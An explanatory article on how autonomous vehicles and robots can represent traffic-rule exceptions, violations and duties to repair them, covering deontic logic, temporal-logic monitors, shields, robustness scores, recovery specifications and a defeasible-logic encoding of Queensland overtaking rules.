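# What autonomous vehicles and robots should do after a traffic or safety rule has been broken

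## Exceptions, violations and the duties that follow them

In an autonomous vehicle, computers monitor the road, choose the path and control the steering and brakes for all or part of a trip. These vehicles share public roads with human drivers and are subject to the same traffic codes, while robots in homes, warehouses and factories have their own safety rules. The best-known rules apply before anything has gone wrong, such as "do not cross the solid line" or "keep out of this area". Traffic law also lists cases in which a driver may cross the line, and it sets duties for a driver who has crossed it wrongly, has hit something, or meets somebody else who is breaking the law. A machine needs these exceptions and duties too, in a form that software can apply.

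Violations of lane-marking rules alone can be common. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a national competition in China in which an onboard monitor checked 20 automated-driving systems on real roads with simulated traffic. It found that 85% of the systems made illegal manoeuvres across lane markings, some of them over double solid yellow lines. The systems came from research institutions and faced deliberately complex city scenarios, so the figure is not an estimate for cars in commercial service.

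### Obligation, prohibition and permission

A norm is a rule about what someone ought to do, ought not to do or may do. Deontic logic is the branch of logic that studies norms. It differs from the logic of necessity, in which whatever is necessary is always the case, because people can violate obligations and impermissible things do happen, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) points out.

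Most traffic norms hold only under some condition. A common notation puts the condition to the right of a vertical bar. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, uses it in this form:

- O(p|q) makes p obligatory when q holds.
- F(p|q) forbids p when q holds. It is the same norm as O(¬p|q), an obligation not to do p, since ¬ stands for "not".
- P(p|q) expressly permits p when q holds.

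An act is weakly permitted if no norm forbids it. Neufeld's P(p|q), in the third line, is a strong permission, which is explicitly stated and overrides a prohibition. In Neufeld's example, a driver may not proceed at a red light, F(proceed|red), but may turn right if it is safe, P(turn right|red and safe). Human readers see at once that the permission is an exception to the prohibition. Software needs this stated explicitly, including the fact that turning right counts as proceeding. It also needs a definition of "safe", and Neufeld suggests counting movement within 1 m of another object as unsafe.

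A violation is a state or action that a norm in force forbids, with no exception covering it. Planning software tests for this at every time step. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) ranks 25 rules by priority and counts a rule as violated at a given step if it is applicable and its violation condition is true. For the stop sign, that condition is being less than 5 m from the sign at more than 0.5 m/s. This only approximates the law, because a driver who has stopped properly and then pulls away also meets the condition. Whether the software counts that as a violation depends on how the designer defines "applicable".

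### A van beside a solid line

Most of what follows uses the example of a delivery van that has stopped in its lane on a city street, next to a solid centre line. To pass it, an automated car must drive 25 m with part of its body over the line, which takes about 3 s at 30 km/h (8.3 m/s). Oncoming traffic travels at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), close to the limit of 30 mph (48 km/h) that the Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders* gives for most lit streets in England and Scotland.

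An oncoming car covers about 42 m in those 3 s, and the automated car itself needs 25 m, so the lane has to be clear for at least 67 m when the pass begins. If the nearest oncoming car is closer than that, the two will meet before the lane is free again. The 67 m includes no safety margin and assumes that the automated car is already moving at 30 km/h. If it has to start from a standstill behind the van and accelerates at 2 m/s², the same 25 m takes about 5 s and the clear stretch has to be about 96 m long.

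British law has a rule for exactly this case. Rule 129 of the Highway Code covers double white lines where the nearer line is solid. A driver must not cross or straddle the line, apart from safely entering premises or a side road, but may cross it "if necessary, provided the road is clear" to pass a stationary vehicle. In the notation above, and leaving out the side roads:

- F(cross|solid line)
- P(cross|solid line, stationary vehicle ahead, crossing necessary, road clear)

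Rule 129 puts no number on "clear" or on "necessary". The 67 m is one designer's possible reading of the former.

### Four situations at the same van

Suppose first that the road ahead is empty for 150 m. The car pulls out, passes the van and returns to its lane. This is an exception in the strict sense because the permission applied throughout, so the car violated no rule and has nothing to put right.

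The literature does not always keep to that sense. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025), a survey of methods for making automated vehicles follow the law, describes a system with a base rule against crossing a solid line and an exception layer for passing a stalled vehicle with caution. According to the survey, such a system can log an emergency manoeuvre as one that broke a rule but was legally permissible. Under the definitions used here, a manoeuvre cannot be both. The difference matters in practice because a violation, unlike a permitted act, may bring duties to return, to report or to explain.

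If the code has no such exception and forbids both crossing the line and obstructing traffic, a car behind a van that will not move soon must break one rule or the other. The American robotaxi company Waymo describes roughly this problem. Futurism quotes its senior director of product management, Chris Ludwick, as saying that road rules "can even conflict with each other", with a stopped delivery truck and a double yellow line as the example. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) reports that Waymo's cars now go around the truck. Rule 129 permits the same manoeuvre in Britain. Whether it is an exception or a forced choice between two violations depends on the text of the local code, which a car's cameras cannot determine.

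A forced choice can also arise in the middle of a lawful pass. One second after the automated car pulls out, another car turns into the street 40 m ahead and comes towards it. The automated car needs another 2 s to get clear. In that time the other car covers 28 m, and the two together cover about 44 m, which is more than the gap between them. If the automated car carries on, they will collide unless the other driver brakes. If it stops, it will be standing in the oncoming lane beside the van. The road is no longer clear, so the permission to cross the line has lapsed, but every option keeps the car over the line for a while. The car can only choose the least bad violation. Designers commonly prepare for this by ranking the rules. In the 25-rule catalogue, avoiding a collision with another vehicle is at level 9, and a limit on jerk, the abrupt change of acceleration that passengers feel as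 a jolt, is at level 1.

A different problem arises when the car is over the line without permission, for example because its software misjudged the gap or because it has left the van well behind and not moved back. In a similar case in San Francisco in April 2024, a Waymo car crossed the solid line to overtake a group of people on electric scooters and unicycles and, according to heise online's *Robotaxi in oncoming traffic*, stayed in the oncoming lane for a good 30 seconds. At the speed in the running example, a car would cover 250 m in that time, ten times the distance needed to pass the van. According to The Washington Times (2024), Waymo said the car had begun a passing manoeuvre and stayed in the lane too long.

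At that point the car must return to its lane. A norm that comes into force because another norm was violated is a reparational norm, and the violated norm is the primary norm. In the van example, the reparational norm might be written O(return to lane|over the line without permission). Its discharge is the event that fulfils and ends it, which here occurs when the whole car is back on its own side. The van is in the way for part of the 25 m, so "return" cannot mean "steer left at once", and the duty needs its own conditions, as the prohibition did.

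Logicians call such norms contrary-to-duty obligations and studied them long before engineers did. Chisholm's *Contrary-to-Duty Imperatives and Deontic Logic* (1963) was among the first works on them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives the everyday example of a borrower who should return a library book by the due date and must pay a fine if they don't. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes a machine that ought to keep a medicine cabinet full and, if the cabinet is not full, ought to make sure an order goes out next.

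Reparational norms and exceptions are easy to confuse because both have the form "do not do this, but if such and such, then that". *Cancelling and overshadowing* (van der Torre and Tan, 1995) distinguishes them by what happens to the original obligation. An exception cancels the obligation, so it can no longer be violated. A violation only overshadows it, meaning that the new duty takes priority but the original one still applies. The car that passes the van on a clear road has no duty to stay on its own side for those 3 s, but the car that lingers in the oncoming lane is violating that duty the entire time, even while it looks for a gap to return. The same is true of a car that crossed because every option was bad. The lack of a better choice may excuse the crossing, but the car must still go back.

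Robots that work off the road also need to distinguish exceptions from violations. In *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot arm push a cube across a grid of nine cells, with the centre cell off-limits. A green sign creates an exception that permits the cube to enter the centre. If the cube ends up there without permission, the robot must take it out, and the software changes the goal to the nearest legal cell. They write the prohibition and the duty to remove the cube as a single rule, joined by a compensation operator (⊗) that puts the duty in force when the robot violates the prohibition.

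The van's driver may also have broken a rule, before the car arrived. On a British road with double white lines, the Highway Code's *Waiting and parking* forbids stopping except to pick up or set down passengers or to load or unload goods. It also forbids leaving a vehicle where it causes unnecessary obstruction. The driver may therefore stop to carry parcels to a door, but not to go for lunch. The automated car can seldom detect why the van has stopped, but the reason doesn't affect whether the car may pass, because Rule 129 requires only that the vehicle ahead be stationary.

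Speeding by an oncoming driver is more dangerous. At 80 km/h instead of 50, a car covers 67 m in 3 s, and the clear stretch needed grows from 67 m to 92 m. An automated car that sees a gap of 70 m and assumes a lawful speed will pull out into a head-on conflict. It has a duty to hold back, or to get out of the way if it has already started, even though it has done nothing wrong. Rule 147 of the Highway Code sets a similar duty. A driver should slow down and hold back when another road user pulls out into the driver's path at a junction, and should not drive up close behind to intimidate that road user.

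In law, one party's violation often creates a duty for another. Lawniczak and Benzmüller (2025), in *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, found an example in the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. When a notified body (an organisation with official standing to assess AI systems) fails in its obligations, the authority that designated it must restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation. They also observe that some duties in the Act depend on what a party has reason to believe rather than on the facts. An autonomous vehicle is always in that position, because it responds to the violations it detects, and some of those may not have happened.

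### From sensors to steering

An automated vehicle or mobile robot typically runs the same loop many times a second. Perception software turns raw measurements from sensors such as cameras and radar into things a rule can refer to, such as a stationary van, a solid line or an oncoming car 70 m away. Prediction software estimates where other road users will be over the next few seconds. A planner compares possible paths and speeds and picks one, and a controller converts the choice into steering, throttle and brake commands. Manas and colleagues show that engineers can build rules into several points in this loop. In perception, logical constraints help rule out inconsistent interpretations of the scene. Prediction software can treat other drivers as law-abiding or estimate how likely one of them is to break the law. In the planner, engineers can remove forbidden manoeuvres from the options,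 penalise them, or write the rule as a hard constraint, which no accepted plan may break. A separate monitor can then check the chosen plan and reject it before the vehicle carries it out.

An error early in the loop can cause a rule violation later. In the robot-arm experiment of Waldner and colleagues, the planner discarded every push that its software predicted would put the cube in an illegal place. The cube still stayed out of illegal cells in only 64.7% of 400 runs. Adding a small margin for perception uncertainty raised that to 88.7% without changing the rule. The rule could also be read in more than one way, since "not in the centre cell" can refer to the cube's centre or its whole footprint, at fixed moments or along the entire path. Rules about crossing a solid line are ambiguous in the same way. The 25 m in the running example is the distance the car travels between the first and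 last moments that any part of it is over the line. A designer who tracked only the car's midpoint would record a shorter distance and fewer violations for the same drive.

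## Why a rule written only as a prohibition gives no guidance once broken

Suppose the automated car has drifted 0.3 m over the solid line when there is no van to pass, so it had no permission to cross. It should go back, but whether its software steers it back depends on how the designer wrote the rule. Engineers commonly write "do not cross the solid line" as a temporal-logic formula, a hard constraint on the planner, a filter on actions or a numerical score. In each form, a rule that only prohibits crossing no longer separates good conduct from bad once the car has crossed.

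### A formula that stays false

Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about sequences of states. Its best-known version, linear temporal logic (LTL), adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. The simplest translation of the line rule is:

- always(not across the line)

The rule "the car always stays on its own side of the road" is true of a drive only if the car stays on its side at every step. One step over the line makes it false, and nothing the car does afterwards can make it true again. *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* (Mascle, Neider and colleagues, 2018) points out that linear temporal logic (LTL) does not distinguish between a sequence that breaks such a rule once and one that never keeps it.

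Software usually checks a formula of this kind with an automaton, a machine that reads the drive step by step and changes state in response. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, use a standard construction in which the automaton recognises bad prefixes, stretches of behaviour that no continuation can make satisfy the rule. For the line rule it needs two states, "no crossing so far" and "crossed". The first crossing moves it to "crossed", which is a sink state because no later input can move it out. The automaton therefore ends in the same state whether a car gets back across the line within a second or stays out for half a minute, as the San Francisco robotaxi did.

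Mascle and colleagues give the example of a drone that must remain stable throughout its mission. Bad weather makes the take-off shaky, and an LTL monitor reports a violation. The report does not change when the drone steadies a few minutes later, because such a monitor can change its verdict only once, from "unknown" to true or false.

One approach replaces the two truth values with five. For "always in lane", the best value means the car never left its lane, the next means it left but eventually came back for good, and the worst means it was never in its lane at all. This gives some credit for returning but sets no time limit, so a car that took 1 s to return and one that took 30 s get the same value.

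A conditional formula can also stop giving guidance after a violation, by becoming true rather than false. One example is "if other drivers always keep to their lanes, the automated car always keeps a safe distance". If one other driver strays for a single step, the "if" part becomes false, which makes the whole formula true whatever the automated car does. The car then has no duty left under that formula, even though the other driver's violation should have given it an extra one.

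### No plan and no action

Many planners search for the best trajectory among those that satisfy a list of inequalities, rather than evaluating a formula while driving. Manas and colleagues include a ban on crossing solid markings among the rules that engineers write this way. The lateral margin is the distance from the side of the car to the line, positive inside the car's own lane and negative over the line. The hard constraint requires this margin to be at least zero at every planned step.

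The car starts at −0.3 m. If it plans in steps of 0.1 s and can move sideways at no more than 0.5 m/s, it gains at most 0.05 m per step, so the fastest return takes six steps. The first five break the constraint. The optimiser therefore rejects the fastest return along with every other plan, including one that heads for the opposite kerb. The feasible set is empty, so the car's next move depends on whatever the engineers wrote for when the optimiser fails. *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement* (2026) addresses a related case, in which no trajectory can satisfy all the rules because they conflict.

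A shield has the same problem. Shields come from reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a shield as a module that changes or rejects unsafe actions before they take effect. If the car can steer left, steer right or go straight, the shield can reject whichever options are unsafe. At −0.3 m, all three options leave the car over the line 0.1 s later, so the shield rejects all three.

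*Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the general version of this problem. Its shield allows only steps that stay inside the winning region, which is the set of all states from which some strategy can still satisfy the specification. Outside that region no strategy can, so the shield has no basis for preferring one action to another.

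The shield that Goodall and Belardinelli call "recovery-based" works only before a rule is broken. It trains one policy for the task and a second, a backup, that minimises the probability of ever breaking the rule. Before each action, the shield estimates that probability, assuming the backup takes over afterwards. If the risk is too high, the backup acts at once. The designer can spread the total allowed risk evenly, so that 1% over 1,000 steps allows 0.001% per step. When training the backup, they assign the same penalty to every run that contains a violation, whenever it occurs, so the backup gets no reward for returning to compliance quickly.

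### The worst moment sets the score

Signal temporal logic (STL) applies temporal logic to measured quantities such as speed and distance, and can give a drive a grade as well as a pass or fail. The usual grade is called robustness. For the rule "always keep a margin of at least zero", robustness is the smallest margin during the period that the planner scores. A positive grade means the car kept the rule with room to spare, and a negative grade measures how badly the car broke it.

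Suppose a car's margin is measured once per second, and the first three readings are 0.4 m, 0.1 m and −0.3 m. By the fourth reading, the car has either returned to a margin of 0.2 m or is still out of bounds at −0.2 m.

| | Margins (m) | Lowest | Average | Third highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns | 0.4, 0.1, −0.3, 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Stays out | 0.4, 0.1, −0.3, −0.2 | −0.3 | 0.0 | −0.2 |

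Both drives have a robustness of −0.3, so a planner that maximises robustness gains nothing by returning, and it will stay out if that saves even a little time. *SparseMax-dSTL* (2026) traces this to calculating robustness with minimums and maximums, which make it depend on one quantity at one time.

The tie lasts as long as the crossing remains within the scored period. A planner that scored only the fourth second would compare 0.2 with −0.2 and choose to return. But it would also discard the fact that the car had crossed, so it could not apply any duty that depends on that fact, such as a duty to report.

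Averages break the tie because they count every reading. But the plain average in the table is flawed, since it gives a positive grade of 0.1 to a drive that broke the rule. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) avoids this with a measure that is positive only for drives that satisfy the specification. A simple way to get a similar effect is to count positive margins as zero before averaging. The car that returns then scores −0.075, and the car that stays out scores −0.125.

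*Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) instead counts how much time the car spends in compliance. If the rule requires three compliant seconds out of four, the grade is the third-highest margin, which is 0.1 for the car that returns and −0.2 for the other. This rewards the return, but the car passes despite having crossed. The designer has turned a prohibition into permission to violate it for one second in four. Other planners combine the size of a violation with its duration, according to the survey of such measures in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026).

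It is reasonable to keep the minimum margin as a guide for a car that has not yet broken the rule. *SparseMax-dSTL* cites an earlier observation that a measure of the most critical moment suits safety-critical control. If the margin is the distance to a pedestrian, a good average does not make up for one reading below zero.

### Why adding the duty to the formula does not help

An obvious repair is to write the duty to return into the specification next to the prohibition. In LTL this has no effect, as Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni (2022), in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, proved. Let q mean that the car has no permission to cross, p that it is in its lane, and r that it is steering back. The two norms become:

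- Primary norm: always(q → p)
- Reparational norm: always((q and not p) → r)

Joined with "and", they are equivalent to the primary norm alone:

1. If the primary norm holds throughout, "q and not p" is never true, so the reparational norm holds automatically and so does the conjunction.
2. If the conjunction holds, the primary norm holds, because it is one of the two parts.

A car that has crossed fails the formula combining the ban on crossing with the duty to return, whether it returns or not. Adding the duty therefore doesn't change which drives satisfy the formula, and any shield or planner that depends only on which drives satisfy it will behave the same with or without the duty.

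Neufeld and colleagues call a drive fully compliant if it breaks no norm. They also consider a weaker standard, under which a drive still complies if it breaks the primary norm but fulfils the matching reparational one. Under the weaker standard, the primary norm has no effect unless another norm depends on it, leaving only the duty to return. A car could cross the line any number of times, provided that it steered back each time. They illustrate this with an old puzzle in deontic logic, which combines "you ought not to kill" with "if you kill, you ought to kill gently". Any number of killings would meet the weaker standard if each was done gently. They accept this standard where the law treats compensation as settling the matter.

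They tried both standards on a simple game in which a merchant crosses a forest to sell wood and ore. The merchant must avoid dangerous areas and, if it is in one, must negotiate with the bandits there by handing over its goods. Under full compliance, the merchant couldn't leave home because every way out led through a dangerous area. Under the weaker standard, its best route went through both dangerous areas, although it could have avoided one. A separate program, which works out the applicable norms at each step and picks a "lesser evil" when no action complies, produced the behaviour they wanted. The comparison is small, and they selected the best LTL-compliant routes by hand because the shielding tool was unfinished, but the absorption result doesn't depend on the game.

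Another theorem in the same paper shows that rewording the rule in LTL would not help, because LTL can describe the drives that comply with an obligation but cannot express the obligation itself. Suppose an LTL formula expressed "p is obligatory when q" and was true of exactly the drives that comply. Its negation would express "p is not obligatory when q". No drive can violate the absence of an obligation, so every drive would satisfy the negation. A compliant drive would then satisfy both the formula and its negation, which is impossible.

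One solution is to give the two rules separate verdicts. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (2020) describes a monitor that checks the first rule until it is permanently violated, then checks a second, compensating rule. In a simpler version of this scheme, compensating behaviour from before the violation could count, as if a driver could return to the lane before leaving it. The corrected version counts only behaviour after the violation. Designers can also reset the automaton after each violation, as some training methods do.

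### Whether designers can rule violations out

A vehicle that never broke a rule would not need guidance on what to do afterwards. *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law* (Prakken, 2017), a study based on Dutch law, describes three ways to make a vehicle lawful. Under regimentation, designers build the vehicle so that it cannot behave unlawfully, and they may check its behaviour against a formal model of the law before release. Under the reasoning approach, the vehicle works out what the law requires as it drives. Under the training approach, it learns lawful behaviour from many examples, and developers test the result instead of proving it correct.

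Only regimentation is meant to guarantee compliance, and Prakken doubts that it can. Designers would have to predict what the vehicle will meet and how it will respond. This becomes harder as the vehicle becomes more autonomous and its surroundings more complex, so checking its behaviour in advance becomes less useful. Some of his technical evidence is old, such as a 2014 report that Google's car detected pedestrians only as moving columns of pixels, but his argument about prediction does not depend on it. The argument is also consistent with the later Chinese competition, where most systems crossed lane markings illegally.

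Prakken adds that a vehicle should sometimes break a rule on purpose. One of his examples is passing a stationary vehicle when no traffic is approaching, even though the law forbids changing lanes there. He calls such driving rule-guided rather than rule-governed, because the law is one consideration among several. On this view, even a perfectly engineered car will sometimes be on the wrong side of a line it may not legally cross.

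What a car can do after a violation depends on which of his three approaches its designer used. A designer who relies on regimentation has no reason to write a rule for what happens after a violation. A trained car will have learned to return to compliance only if its training included cars that had already broken a rule. A reasoning car can derive a duty to return to compliance only if someone has put that duty in its rules, which is easy to forget. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) describes a reasoning system that sorts a vehicle's potential violations into "mitigated" and "punishable" ones. It mentions that a reparation would follow from a punishable violation, but leaves the reparation out of the worked example.

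Part of this criticism does not apply to software verification before release. Engineers at that stage need a sink state, which permanently marks the rule as broken, because they want to find and remove the fault that broke it, whatever the car would have done next. *FIXDRIVE* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach after a drive. It finds the moment of violation in the driving record, and a near miss shortly before it, and a language model then writes a new driving rule to prevent a repeat. This takes less than 15 minutes and costs about $0.08 per violation. The new rule improves the next drive but does not help a car that is currently in violation.

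### Fallbacks, penalties and recovery deadlines

When a car has already crossed the center line, the most common addition to the bare prohibition is a fallback controller, which takes over when the main planner has no acceptable plan. *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes a family of methods that check, at every step, that a backup plan to a known safe region exists. A fallback ensures that the car does something sensible, but not necessarily what the law requires. If the engineers defined "safe" as stationary and clear of obstacles, the car may stop in the oncoming lane, still over the center line.

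A soft constraint replaces the ban with a penalty. One of the robots that Waldner and colleagues simulated could push its cube through the forbidden cell, but each push that broke the rule added a fixed penalty, equal by default to half the width of a cell. Leaving the cell early therefore led to a smaller total penalty than staying. This kind of penalty gives the planner an incentive to return to compliance, which the worst-moment score does not, and the planner always has some plan to choose.

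A planner that only adds a penalty for breaking a rule can keep breaking it whenever returning to compliance would add a larger penalty. Suppose each second over the centre line carries the same penalty as a second of delay. If a car in the oncoming lane would lose 5 s by dropping back behind a slow lorry but can finish overtaking in 4 s, it will stay in that lane. A higher penalty for being over the line could make the car drop back, but the planner would still be weighing time over the line against delay, without representing any duty to return.

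Recovery specifications come closest to a reparational norm. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems*, begin with lane keeping. They argue that "always in lane" is the wrong rule for a car that other vehicles may crowd and whose technology is imperfect. For any requirement φ, they write:

- (not φ) until, within time α, φ holds for a period β

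The car must return to its lane within a time α and then stay there for at least a time β. If α is 3 s and β is 10 s, a car that returns after 1 s and stays for 15 s scores 2 s for returning early and 5 s for staying longer than required. The San Francisco robotaxi would score −27 s on the first measure, meaning it was 27 s late.

Because of the word "until", the formula of Chen and colleagues tests the car's first return to its lane. A car might come back after 1 s, drift out again a second later and return for good after 2.5 s. It would satisfy the looser rule "within 3 s, be in lane for 10 s" but fail the formula, because its first return lasted only a second. *An STL-based Approach to Resilient Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) uses the two scores to choose control actions as well as to grade them.

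Two papers build similar duties into controllers. In *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026), a learning agent must return to a central region within 30 time steps of visiting either of two target areas. It needs a memory of the visit and of the time since then, which a bare prohibition does not supply. The trigger is part of the agent's task, not a violation, but the same method would work for a violation. *Correct-by-Construction Behavior Tree Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) generates controllers that search for a required condition, hold it, and search again if the robot loses it.

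"Resilience" has different meanings in this literature. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (Das, Monir and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the largest disturbance a system can absorb while still meeting its specification, so it concerns only the time before a violation. *Resilience in labeled real-time automata* (2026) uses it to mean recovery. A system has recovered from a fault when everything it can do from then on is something a fault-free system could also do. This test is demanding, but its result depends on what the designer put in the model. If the model contains only lane position, a car passes as soon as it is back in its lane, even if it still has to report what happened.

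A recovery specification cannot replace the prohibition. A car that leaves its lane for 2 s and returns satisfies the formula of Chen and colleagues, and so does a car that never left. Joining the prohibition and the recovery formula with "and" brings back the absorption problem. A car that always stays in its lane satisfies the recovery formula automatically, so the combined rule is equivalent to the prohibition alone. The designer therefore has to keep both and score them separately.

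The formula also covers only one kind of repair, which is making the original condition true again. That is most of what the law requires after a car leaves its lane, but not after a collision. If φ is "not touching another road user", a car that hits a cyclist, breaks contact within a second and drives away counts as having recovered on time and stayed recovered.

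## Writing road rules in defeasible deontic logic

Linear temporal logic can describe the drives that comply with an obligation, but Neufeld and colleagues proved that it cannot express the obligation itself. Defeasible deontic logic (DDL) can express obligations, prohibitions and permissions as rules, and it lets a stronger rule defeat a weaker one. A designer can write a general ban and its exceptions as separate rules, much as a traffic code does, and software then works out which rule prevails.

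### Facts, rules and rankings

The building blocks of DDL are atoms, statements that are either true or false, such as "the car is on an urban road". A chapter in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2022), edited by Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer, describes what a designer can make from them:

- A fact is an atom that holds in the current situation.
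- A strict rule (→) has no exceptions. An example is "motorbike → vehicle".
- A defeasible rule (⇒) holds unless something defeats it. An example is "motorbike ⇒ may edge filter", where edge filtering means riding past other traffic along the edge of the road.
- A defeater (⇝) can block a conclusion but cannot establish one. If the rider lacks the right licence, a defeater stops the software from concluding that the motorbike may edge filter, without proving that it may not.
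- The superiority relation (≫) lists which of two conflicting rules wins.

The ranking is easy to get wrong. In the chapter, the motorbike rule ranks above a rule that vehicles in general may not edge filter, yet the stated conclusion is that the vehicle may not edge filter. If the vehicle is a motorbike, that ranking means it may edge filter.

The language marks obligations, prohibitions and permissions with [O], [F] and [P]. "[P] a" means there is no obligation to avoid a, so a rule that permits an act conflicts with a rule that forbids it.

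### Proving that an ambulance may speed

Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* that a proof in DDL resembles an argument. To prove a conclusion, the software must find a rule that supports it and whose conditions all hold. It must also check that every rule for the opposite conclusion either fails to apply or loses to a stronger rule that does apply.

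Here is a made-up rule base for an ambulance on a road with a limit of 50 km/h:

- s1: ambulance → emergencyVehicle
- r1: urbanRoad ⇒ [F] exceed50
- r2: emergencyVehicle, onCall ⇒ [P] exceed50
- r3: childrenCrossing ⇒ [F] exceed50
- r2 ≫ r1, and r3 ≫ r2

The facts are ambulance, urbanRoad and onCall. The proof that the ambulance may exceed 50 km/h runs as follows:

1. By s1, the ambulance is an emergency vehicle.
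2. Both conditions of r2 now hold, so r2 supports [P] exceed50.
3. The speed limit, r1, also applies and supports the opposite, but r2 is stronger.
4. The remaining opponent is r3, which does not apply because there is no fact that children are crossing.
5. No opposing rule is left, so [P] exceed50 follows.

Suppose the cameras now detect children and add the fact childrenCrossing. Rule r3 applies and r2 does not outrank it, so the proof fails. The software can instead prove [F] exceed50, because r3 outranks r2, the only opposing rule. The designer could add r3 without changing the speed limit or the emergency exception.

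If the designer had forgotten to write r3 ≫ r2, the software could prove neither the permission nor the prohibition, because DDL yields no conclusion from an unresolved conflict. The ambulance's behavior would then depend on code outside the logic. It would speed past the children if that code treated "no prohibition proved" as permission, and slow down if the code required a proved permission.

A vehicle has to repeat such proofs many times a second. Maher proved in *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity* (2001) that the time needed grows only in proportion to the size of the rule base when the rules are propositional, meaning that each atom is a fixed statement without variables. The ambulance rules fit this form, since a designer can treat "[F] exceed50" as a single atom and "[P] exceed50" as its negation. A rule about any driver overtaking any vehicle has variables, so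 with 20 vehicles in view the designer would have to replace it with 380 rules, one for each ordered pair. *Rethinking Defeasible Reasoning* (2020) reports that a variant of the logic takes linear time for propositional rule bases and exponential time for arbitrary ones.

Designers can use an existing reasoner, such as SPINdle or Turnip, instead of programming the proof search themselves. These reasoners take in facts, rules and rankings and return the conclusions. Another implementation uses answer-set programming, in which a solver computes which sets of conclusions fit the rules.

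### Queensland's overtaking rules

The most developed use of DDL for driving is a project from about 2020 to 2024 at Queensland University of Technology and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. *Validation of Autonomous Vehicle Overtaking under Queensland Road Rules* (Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues, 2022) encodes the state's overtaking rules and uses them to judge simulated manoeuvres.

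Encoding the road rules by hand took four steps. The first step broke each sentence into atoms, using five patterns, one of which was subject–predicate–object. For example, "The driver can safely overtake the vehicle" became driver_CanSafelyOvertake_vehicle. The second step sorted the norms by type. "Must not" signals a prohibition, while "means" or "includes" signals a definition, as in the rule that a vehicle includes a bicycle. The third step arranged the atoms into if–then form, and the fourth wrote the result in defeasible deontic logic (DDL) and ranked the rules.

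Rule 140 forbids overtaking unless the driver has a clear view of approaching traffic and can overtake safely. With shorter names for the atoms, the encoding has three lines:

- r140: ⇒ [F] overtake
- r140exc: clearView, safeToOvertake ⇒ [P] overtake
- r140exc ≫ r140

Nothing comes before the arrow in r140, so the ban applies unless the car establishes both of the conditions that lift it. If a lorry blocks the cameras, the atom for a clear view is missing and the ban remains in force. This is a sensible default for a machine with imperfect sensors, but not every rule has it. Rule 143 forbids passing certain long vehicles that display a "do not overtake turning vehicle" sign while they are turning, unless it is safe, so a car that fails to detect the sign will not derive the ban.

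The reasoner treats an atom only as a name, so it cannot infer driver_Overtake_vehicle from driver_OvertakeToTheRightOf_vehicle unless a rule links the two. Sasdelli, in the proceedings edited by Borges and colleagues, describes the same weakness in propositional encodings of the German solid-line rule. Where the road is too narrow to overtake without crossing the line, software given only "do not cross" cannot derive "do not overtake here" until someone adds the premise that overtaking there requires crossing.

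### From simulator data to a verdict

The reasoner works from the atoms that are true at each moment, but a simulator or a car supplies only measurements such as speed, position and lane number. The Queensland project connected the measurements to the atoms with two ontologies, structured vocabularies that define types of thing and the relations between them. One covered the car's behaviour and the other its surroundings, and together they had 63 classes and 96 properties. The simulator filled them with new data every 0.05 s.

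The researchers then wrote 694 database queries to decide whether atoms were true. Some atoms need only one look-up. For vague terms, *Driving Decision Making of Autonomous Vehicle According to Queensland Overtaking Traffic Rules* (Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues, 2023) uses a calculation. The atom for "can be safely overtaken in a marked lane" depends on whether the car has a safe distance and whether it can safely change lane. The paper determines both by comparing measured and calculated values, using methods from earlier traffic research.

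One of their examples is a 13.5 s manoeuvre in which an automated car passes a long vehicle that is signalling a right turn. Five rules with a total of 38 atoms apply. At the moment they examined, the queries had not produced the atom for a clear view of approaching traffic, and Turnip derived that overtaking on the right was forbidden. When they added that atom, the result changed to permitted.

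The project's researchers judge a whole manoeuvre more strictly than its separate steps. In an 11.1 s example from the 2022 study, the reasoner made 222 checks, and the researchers classed the entire manoeuvre as illegal because the car failed to allow for an approaching vehicle at the 118th check, 5.9 s in. This verdict works like the sink state of a temporal-logic monitor, since nothing the car does in the remaining 5.2 s can change it. DDL does not require this approach. The reasoner reached a new conclusion at each step, and a designer could have used the one at step 118 to trigger a new duty.

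### How far drivers agreed

To test the encoding, Bhuiyan and colleagues built eight overtaking scenarios in the simulator, with five manoeuvres in each. Two manoeuvres in each scenario were clearly legal or clearly illegal, and three were borderline. For example, if the calculated safe distance was 10 m, a clear case might have a gap of 1 m or 20 m, and a borderline case might have a gap of 9 m or 11 m.

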